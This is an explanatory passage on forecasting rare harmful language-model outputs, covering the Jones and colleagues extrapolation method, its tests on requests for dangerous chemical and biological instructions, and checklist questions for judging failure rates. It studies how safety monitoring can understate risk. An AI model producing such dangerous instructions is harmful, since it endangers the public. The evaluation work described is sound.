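*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, for measuring failures without waiting for reports. For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give a particular kind of bad answer, even if it has not yet given one. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. It grows because a larger set is more likely to include a question that is unusually effective at producing the bad answer.

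The growth follows a regular pattern. If p is the highest probability expected among n questions, then

−ln(−ln p)

rises in roughly a straight line as ln n increases. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of questions expected in real use.

For example, suppose the worst of ten questions has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Making the test 100 times as large reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, another hundredfold increase will reduce it by a third again, to about 2.67, so the worst of 100,000 questions should have a chance of about one in 460. A developer could make this estimate without having seen any bad answers.

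Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

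Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some of the others were so far off that the average error across all sizes, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a large factor but only a small absolute amount. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which risks to investigate first, but they are too imprecise to show that a serious risk is acceptably small.

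The forecasts also assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source. Another model wrote the questions in these experiments, whereas real users may adapt their requests when the first one fails or use the system in unexpected ways. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, because checking the method at the scale of real use would have cost too much.

Later studies have dealt with parts of this problem. The weighting method of Angell and colleagues estimates the probability of a bad answer to each question with less computation. They also split 7,725 reworded requests into two groups and used estimates from the smaller group to predict the worst risks in the larger one fairly accurately. OpenAI's replay method uses real conversations instead of invented questions, but it does not extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues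 point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. Yet at ChatGPT's volume, a failure that affected one message in ten million would happen hundreds of times a day.

### What to ask about a failure count or success rate

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports how often people accomplished what they set out to do. A sample that large makes random error very small, but several questions remain about this and any similar figure.

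- **What is the denominator?** It could be sessions, tasks or single answers, and some counts have none.
- **Who chose the tasks?** If users did, the figure leaves out the work they kept for themselves.
- **Whose use is missing?** Business customers, people who refuse to share their data and conversations with attached files are common omissions.
- **Who decided what counted as a failure?** It matters whether the judge saw anything beyond the conversation, and whether it could answer that nothing was wrong.
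- **Did anyone check the apparent successes?** Checking only the reported failures can remove false alarms but can't find missed failures.
- **When did the use take place?** Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week with one model than they changed when OpenAI released the next. A comparison of two models based on one week each could therefore mistake an ordinary fluctuation for progress.
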